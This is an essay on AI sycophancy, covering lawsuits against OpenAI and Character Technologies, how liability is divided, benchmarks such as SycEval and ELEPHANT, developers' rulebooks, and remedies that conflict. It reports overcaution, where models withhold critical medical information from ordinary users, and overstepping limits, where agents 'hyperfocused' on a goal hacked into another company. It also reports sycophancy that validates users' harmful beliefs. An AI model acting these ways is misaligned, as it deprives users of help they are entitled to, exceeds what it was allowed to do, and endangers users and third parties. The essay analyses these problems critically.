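Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement with Graciela Dela Torre, aiding her abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The first two claims normally require knowledge and intent. In its motion to dismiss, quoted by Kalish, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a tool that uses statistics to predict words, not a person. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the tool.

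Nippon replied that it is suing OpenAI, so what matters is the company's state of mind. It made three points, which differ in strength:

- OpenAI showed an intent to interfere through the way it trained the model. Training may show that OpenAI wanted to please users in general, but that is a long way from wanting one of them to break a particular settlement.
- OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats through a programme that monitors conversations. This would help more if Nippon could prove it, though software that scans a chat doesn't necessarily give anyone at the company knowledge of what is in it.
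- Under product liability law, OpenAI is responsible for its tool. This avoids the question of intent, but none of Nippon's three claims is a product liability claim, and that body of law seldom covers purely financial losses like Nippon's.

The two sides also disagree about whether software could have intent. Nippon cites Stanford legal scholars who found that AI agents behave in ways the law associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon then pointed out to the court that OpenAI had called its own agents "hyperfocused" on a goal when describing an incident in which they hacked into another company. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's legal abilities but calls it a mere predictor of words. But the company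 could consistently believe that a machine can draft a good motion without wanting anything, much as a calculator can do sums.

The licensing claim may not depend on intent. Kalish notes that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the Illinois law, because people may represent themselves but may not have an unlicensed person do it for them. Nippon sued under a statute from the 1800s that was written for individuals, though Kalish considers a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services the more obvious fit. To win on this claim, Nippon would not have to prove that ChatGPT flattered Dela Torre. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

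Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares OpenAI's view of the technology but draws a different conclusion. He said in September that he would resist describing AI agents as having "wills and desires of their own", and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. This approach works well for an agent that carries out an order, but less well for sycophancy, which developers usually haven't ordered and often say they don't want.

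### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

A claim for defective design doesn't require proof of intent. The main precedent is Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. She allowed claims for defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to Gringras's summary in *Defensive AI*, she reasoned that the app resembled a mass-produced good because it had a definite presence on the user's device and the company distributed it uniformly.

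Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Sycophancy could be either. If training has made every copy of a model tend to agree with users, that tendency looks like a defect, but any particular flattering sentence looks like expression. Plaintiffs would presumably complain about the tendency and offer the sentences as evidence of it.

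It was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Whether a chatbot counts as a product remains open, and OpenAI argues in the suits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT isn't one.

AI companies might also invoke section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. Gringras argues that the law almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, because the company's own system writes them, and notes that Character Technologies did not raise this defense in *Garcia*.

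If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the GPT-4o update, the alternative is easy to identify, because OpenAI went back to the previous version within days. A plaintiff would find it harder to show that the previous version would have prevented a particular injury, since it may have been sycophantic too.

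Foreseeability is harder to prove when the victim is a third party. In the Florida suits, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a good answer to the claim that it should have warned somebody about him, but a weaker one to a claim about design. A design claim only requires that the company could have expected some users to hurt people if the model encouraged them, even if it could not have known which ones.

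OpenAI also faces suits in California over a mass shooting in Canada. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI argues it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats. The comparison is imperfect, because therapists treat a limited number of patients and are trained to judge whether a threat is serious. But a company that has received a letter naming both the dangerous user and the target, as Doe says OpenAI had, knows much more than one that only has the user's chats on its servers.

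### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

Suppose a developer trains a model, and another company builds it into a diagnostic program for hospitals. A doctor types in her diagnosis, which is wrong. The program agrees, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

The developer is responsible for the model's tendency to agree, which it could have measured and reduced. The deployer chose how to present the model. The deployer made the problem worse if its form asks for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the model's, or if it told the model to be supportive of clinicians. If the deployer trained the model further, it may have introduced the problem. According to Mondaq, the FTC's theory would also cover deployers, including customers who fine-tune a model and put it to use.

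The doctor owes the patient competent care whatever the program tells her. She can't defend a careless diagnosis by pointing out that the software agreed with it. How careless she was depends partly on what she had reason to know, and the developer and deployer control much of that.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US drug law, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. If courts extended this doctrine to diagnostic software, a developer that had properly warned the doctor could defeat a patient's claim that it failed to warn.

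The warning would have to be specific. A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell a doctor that the program tends to repeat her mistakes back to her. A better one would advise her to enter the case before her diagnosis, or to say when she is unsure, which Lopez and colleagues found helped some models. The doctrine mainly concerns warnings, so the patient could still argue that the design was defective.

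Patients who ask a chatbot themselves have no intermediary. Gringras cites *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), in which New Jersey's highest court held that drug companies lose the protection of the learned intermediary doctrine if they market directly to consumers. Someone in Scott Winters's position could make the same argument about a chatbot that anyone can consult at home.

Many US states divide liability by percentages of fault. A jury might assign 60% to the doctor, 25% to the developer and 15% to the deployer. Where each pays only its own share, the developer owes less for every percentage point of fault it shifts to the doctor. The patient loses any share owed by someone who can't pay, and so may gain from shifting fault back to the developer.

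Deliberate crimes complicate the division because courts often treat a user's crime as the sole legal cause of the victim's injury. OpenAI relies on this idea in Florida. The common law makes an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless precisely because such a crime was likely. If a model validates paranoid suspicions about relatives, violence against a relative is arguably one of the risks that make the design careless. The exception wouldn't help a plaintiff much if the model had merely supplied facts to someone already planning a murder.

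### When fear of liability leads to refusals

A company worried about all this could make its assistant disagree more or say less. Gringras argues that many companies have made their assistants say less about medicine, and that this hurts patients. In an example from the article, a woman asks a chatbot about persistent headaches, odd peripheral vision and weight loss. These symptoms suggest a pituitary tumour, but the chatbot tells her that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes. A doctor who describes the same symptoms gets the likely diagnosis and a recommendation for an urgent scan.

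Gringras reports that, in a preregistered study, six leading models withheld critical information from ordinary users but gave it to people who seemed to be physicians. People with no doctor to ask lose the most. OpenAI has counted an average of more than 580,000 health-related messages a week to ChatGPT from parts of the United States classed as hospital deserts.

The study compares answers, so it can't establish that legal concerns caused the difference. Developers may also have worried about frightening people or encouraging them to treat themselves. But the study does show that a model can have accurate information and still not give it to the person who needs it, and a larger threat of damages could plausibly make that worse.

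Withholding information also carries legal risks. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who had no duty to help can become liable by starting to help and doing it carelessly. In a 1935 New York case, a department store's staff moved a sick woman to the store's infirmary, where she died hours later, out of sight of anyone who might have called an ambulance. Gringras compares the chatbot to that store. A vague, comforting answer may stop someone from seeing a doctor. Some courts ask only whether the careless help increased the risk of harm, so a patient might not have to prove that she would certainly have sought treatment.

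A chatbot that is too cautious can therefore do much the same damage to a user and the people who depend on her as one that is too agreeable. The cautious chatbot may tell the woman with the headaches not to worry because a diagnosis seems risky, and the agreeable one may tell her the same thing because she hopes to hear that she is fine.

Courts could reduce developers' incentive to make assistants refuse by defining a defect carefully. The test proposed by Stanford Law School checks whether an assistant's assessment changes with the user's hopes, and it scores a refusal like any other answer. A developer couldn't pass by making its assistant stay silent or disagree by default.

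The same article suggests that an assistant should still explain the law when users mention their own case, because refusing would deprive people who can't afford a lawyer of the only explanation they are likely to get. Before recommending a step or drafting a document, the assistant would slow down, ask for missing facts and raise counterarguments. It would stop and send users to a lawyer if they faced a deadline, had a final judgment against them or already had a lawyer. Under this approach, Dela Torre would still have learned what a signed release means, and Nippon would have had fewer motions to answer.

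## Which kinds of sycophancy get fixed first

A developer needs a test to show whether a change has reduced sycophancy, and the choice of test partly determines who benefits. If the test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the developer will mostly protect users from false beliefs. If the same model still told the man who skipped his sister's wedding that he had set a healthy boundary, the test would miss it, because that answer contains no fact to check.

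### Whom the benchmarks count

SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, measures how often models change their answers to factual questions when those answers are disputed. Models did so in about 58% of cases, but in roughly three-quarters of those the objection moved them from a wrong answer to a right one. Those users ended up better informed, even if a model that yields to any objection is unreliable. The 58% figure therefore doesn't measure how many users were misinformed.

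DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published the same year, tests for sycophancy alongside five other dark patterns, including brand bias and attempts to keep the user talking. This grouping suits the manipulation framing because it treats the user as someone a product steers. But DarkBench scores the model's responses and doesn't measure whether they steered anyone.

ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests social validation. It compares how often models and people validate the user, avoid giving direct advice, accept the user's framing of a problem and endorse the user's conduct. A model also scores worse if it tells both parties to a dispute that they are right. The test includes the other party only to check whether the model favours whoever is asking.

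Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that these benchmarks can rank the same model in opposite ways. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The two benchmarks compared Gemini with different models, which may explain part of the reversal. Ye and colleagues think the main reason is that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. In their view, a model trained to withstand factual objections may still flatter people who ask for personal advice. For example, OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

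The review also counted how many papers dealt with each kind of behaviour. A paper can appear more than once in the table.

| What the model accommodates | Papers on open agreement, praise or validation | Papers on subtler forms |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims or logic | 44 | 11 |
| The user's opinions, values or interpretations | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
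| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 |

Researchers have concentrated on open agreement with factual errors, which is the easiest kind of sycophancy to score. They have paid less attention to subtler forms such as leaving out alternatives, as happened to the user who saw only the four favourable reports on a business idea. Every row in the table describes something about the user, so the burned customer would not appear in the results, even though they could be the victim in any of these cases.

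Ye and colleagues don't describe any benchmark that measures losses to third parties. The nearest substitutes are Lopez and colleagues' count of potentially fatal treatment steps and the count of apologies in the *Science* experiments. Both outcomes matter to someone outside the conversation, but neither study tracked what happened to that person.

Researchers disagree about what a test should count even when the user is the only person affected. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the experts often disagreed about particular behaviours. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while subtle accommodation of the user as a person, such as a deferential tone or softened feedback, averaged 0.14.

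That low score may be a mistake, because Ryu and colleagues' participants felt about as closed-minded with the passive assistant as with the flattering one. If experts hardly regard such behaviour as sycophantic, developers are unlikely to fix it early. Only one of the 24 behaviours concerned the potential consequences of the user's actions.

### Measuring people and weighing severity

Most benchmarks examine a model's replies without involving users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) objected that none of the evaluations they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. Only one used human raters, who assessed the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggested that researchers who haven't measured perception use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

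Criticism based on what users perceive is a poor guide to harm, since people who don't notice flattery can't report it. But researchers who infer harm from replies alone have even weaker evidence, because they haven't checked how the replies affected anyone.

An experiment by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Ye and colleagues, tested the effects of validating language and one-sided facts separately. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts might therefore produce a less pleasant assistant that misled people about as much as before.

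Li and colleagues propose ranking cases by severity as well as counting them. They rate how badly an answer departs from good reasoning and evidence, and what real-world consequences it could have, then combine the two ratings into low, medium or high severity. In one of their examples, ChatGPT drops its own suggestion and praises a user's judgement without reassessing the question. They rate the damage to reasoning as high and the real-world impact as low, which makes the case medium severity overall.

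The second part covers downstream consequences without limiting them to the user, so it could include consequences for a patient or a customer. But the scale doesn't account for who bears them, so a user's gamble with their own money and a gamble with someone else's could receive the same rating. A high severity rating also requires clear distortion or reinforcement of false beliefs. An assistant that slightly softens a warning to a surgeon might not qualify, even if a patient dies as a result.

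Nobody has yet shown that people can apply the scale consistently. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 48 invented conversations. They agreed reasonably well on whether a reply was sycophantic, but the pilot didn't test the severity ratings.

### Three problems and one engineering team

Suppose a company finds three kinds of sycophancy in its assistant and has enough engineers to fix one of them this year.

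- Problem A misleads 1,000,000 users once each, and each loses $1.
- Problem B repeatedly validates 100,000 users, who weigh their decisions less carefully but lose no money.
- Problem C affects 1,000 professional decisions. The professionals lose nothing, but each decision costs other people $5,000.

| Problem | People misled about a fact | People whose deliberation weakens | Total financial loss |
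|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | Few | $1 million |
| B | Few | 100,000 | $0 |
| C | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | $5 million |

The company will fix A first if it counts misinformed users, B if it counts users whose own thinking has suffered, and C if it adds up the money lost. An ordinary sample of conversations would probably lead it to fix A, because C is a thousand times rarer and the replies may look the same. For example, "Yes, that figure is right" can cost one user a dollar and another user's client $5,000.

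The financial ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because some of the professionals would have made the same mistake without the assistant. If sycophancy caused only 20% of the losses in C, it accounts for $1 million, which is no more than the losses in A. Causation is uncertain in A too, but the company can estimate it by giving some users a corrected answer. To do the same for C, it would need clients' or patients' records, which it seldom has.

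Problem B comes last only because nobody has assigned a monetary value to weakened deliberation. If that harm were valued at $10 per user, B would equal A, and at $50 it would equal C. The £15,000 award in *Rees* was far higher than either amount, though it was for a far more serious intrusion. A company that leaves the value at zero is making a judgement about B, just as it would be if it chose $50.

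The choice matters less if one fix solves several problems. Training a model to stand by correct answers could help with both A and C, since an accountant and a casual user can ask it to confirm the same wrong figure, but it would do less for B. According to Ye and colleagues, researchers have found that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can adjust one without the other. A team could therefore eliminate false confirmations and leave the flattery unchanged.

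### What developers' rulebooks cover

Companies also set priorities through the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's main one is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the Spec, since February 2025, the assistant should not change its position solely to agree with the user, and should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that gives out praise. In April 2025 OpenAI linked this rule to its ban on white lies. Under the December 2025 version, white lies go too far when they amount to sycophancy and are "against the user's best interest".

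Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. It places sycophancy under concern for the user's wellbeing, and describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as "corrosive". Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treats sycophancy as a failure to be an accurate source of information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. OpenAI's approach is therefore closer to the honesty framing and Anthropic's to the manipulation framing. Ye and colleagues also find that neither company clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or the omission of other views.

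Both companies mention third parties in other parts of these documents. The Model Spec's general aims include preventing serious harm to users "or others". Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh harm to third parties when deciding how to help, and to consider whether the person at risk has consented. Either rule could cover the flattering answer that led to the customer's burns. But a sycophancy test based only on the passages about sycophancy would test for harm to the user.

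This matters because OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the Model Spec, using a set of tests presented in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A separate test for harm to others might catch an assistant that helps someone plan an assault, but it could easily miss one that tells a manager that an unsafe plan is well judged, because nothing in the manager's request looks dangerous.

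Anthropic's published figures on sycophancy show a similar focus on the user. The company used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says the classifier checked for willingness to push back, steadiness when challenged, proportionate praise and frankness. None of these criteria covers whether Claude considered the person the user was talking about.

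The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used synthetic training data to roughly halve the rate for relationships in two later models, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. Although spirituality had the higher rate, starting with relationships probably did more for third parties, because those conversations nearly always involve somebody else. The lower rate doesn't show how many partners or relatives were better off.

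Some lawmakers also define the problem by its effect on the user. The March 2026 version of California's SB 1119, a bill on children's companion chatbots, described excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues point out that companies can't comply reliably until someone establishes which behaviours have that effect. Harm to a classmate whom the child bullies would fall outside the definition unless the chatbot had also impaired the child's own choices.

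### Would "harmful manipulation" cover sycophancy?

Developers use separate frameworks for the most serious risks from their models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

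Ordinary sycophancy would not meet the framework's threshold. The category covers deliberate misuse of a model, but an assistant can flatter a user without anyone exploiting it. None of the three invented problems would count as severe compared with a biological attack. The framework doesn't mention sycophancy, but Google DeepMind leaves less severe risks to its other safety practices, so the company may still address it there. Sycophancy alone, however, won't trigger the reviews that can hold back a release under the framework.

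The company's methods could still help detect sycophancy. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to conditions with or without an AI model that might steer them, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. To detect sycophancy, researchers would have to compare the groups as well as each person's attitudes before and after. Flattery tends to confirm what people already think, so their attitudes may change very little, as with the ordinary chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's puzzle.

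Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's definition of harmful manipulation, quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), covers strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

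A popular assistant reaches a large population, and one that tells a general what he hopes to hear about his troops is influencing a high-stakes decision. The word "strategic" is harder to apply, because a model that learned to please people has no plan for what they should believe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, by contrast, can apply without any intention to manipulate.

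Sycophancy might fit better among the other risks that the code says companies should identify, such as risks to public health and safety. The Future of Life Institute writes that AI systems have caused real harm to people seeking mental health support "or to others around them", and names sycophancy as one way this can happen. Widespread reinforcement of delusions could plausibly be a public health risk, and classifying it that way would cover harm to relatives as well as users.

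Another obstacle is the Act's idea of systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explain that this idea centres on dangers specific to the most advanced models. Sycophancy isn't specific to them, since even the small Llama3-8B showed it in the drug-name study. A developer could argue that its newest model adds little to a problem that small models already have, though the newest model may have far more users, who may trust it more.

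### When remedies conflict

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to be sycophantic, and it can backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models on contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a hint that the answer was yes or that it was no, and compared how often the model answered yes in each case. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

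S = log₁₀(P(yes | the user leans yes) / P(yes | the user leans no))

If a model answers yes 80% of the time to users who lean yes and 40% of the time to those who lean no, S is about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. This method doesn't require a known right answer, so it can detect influence on questions where a factual test can't.

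An instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse, and it helped least when users sounded most certain. It worked much better to give the model ten worked examples in which it considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For users who sounded certain, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users, and its score fell to −0.37. It then answered yes less than half as often to people who leaned yes as to people who leaned no. Such a model could mislead someone whose belief was correct, and anyone relying on that person would also be affected.

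Blunter answers may also drive people away, since users tend to prefer sycophantic ones. People who depend on an assistant for comfort might have the strongest reason to leave a critical one. Suppose 100 users have dangerous suspicions about a relative, and 10 of them would hurt someone after talking to an agreeable assistant. A blunter assistant halves the risk for those who stay, but 40 leave. Whether this endangers third parties depends on where those 40 go.

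- If they move to a rival as agreeable as the old assistant, 3 of the 60 who stayed and 4 of the 40 who left hurt someone. The total falls from 10 to 7.
- If the rival triples the original risk, 12 of the 40 hurt someone, and the total rises to 15.

Losing users doesn't by itself make bluntness a mistake. In this example, the blunter assistant does more harm than good only if the risk among users who leave rises above 17.5%. A company can't easily observe that risk, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate it, because a high estimate would justify keeping its customers happy.

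A developer might avoid the trade-off by training an assistant to stay kind without endorsing false beliefs. An assistant can tell a frightened man that his fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that his mother is spying on him. Praise and agreement are separate inside models, which suggests that engineers could train for this. The warmth study is less encouraging because making its models kinder also made them less accurate.

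Protecting third parties creates a different problem. Stopping a manager from endangering customers isn't strictly paternalistic, because paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. But the assistant usually knows the third party only through the user's description. If it urges a woman to consider her husband's feelings when he has been violent towards her, it restricts her for the benefit of someone who has no claim to her patience. It can also be overbearing in milder cases, such as the woman with the job offer. She may have discussed her father's care with him for months, and if the assistant raises the subject in every reply, it treats her as if she hadn't thought of it.

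How much the assistant should interfere plausibly depends on how serious the danger is and how much the assistant knows. With the woman who has the job offer, it could mention her father once, ask whether they have talked, and then help with the move. The heater manager's plan puts strangers at risk of burns, and they have had no say in it, so the assistant has good reason to keep objecting and to refuse to write the endorsement. Refusing would do the manager little harm. If fear of liability made the assistant just as unhelpful to the woman, she would lose a useful adviser and her father would gain nothing.
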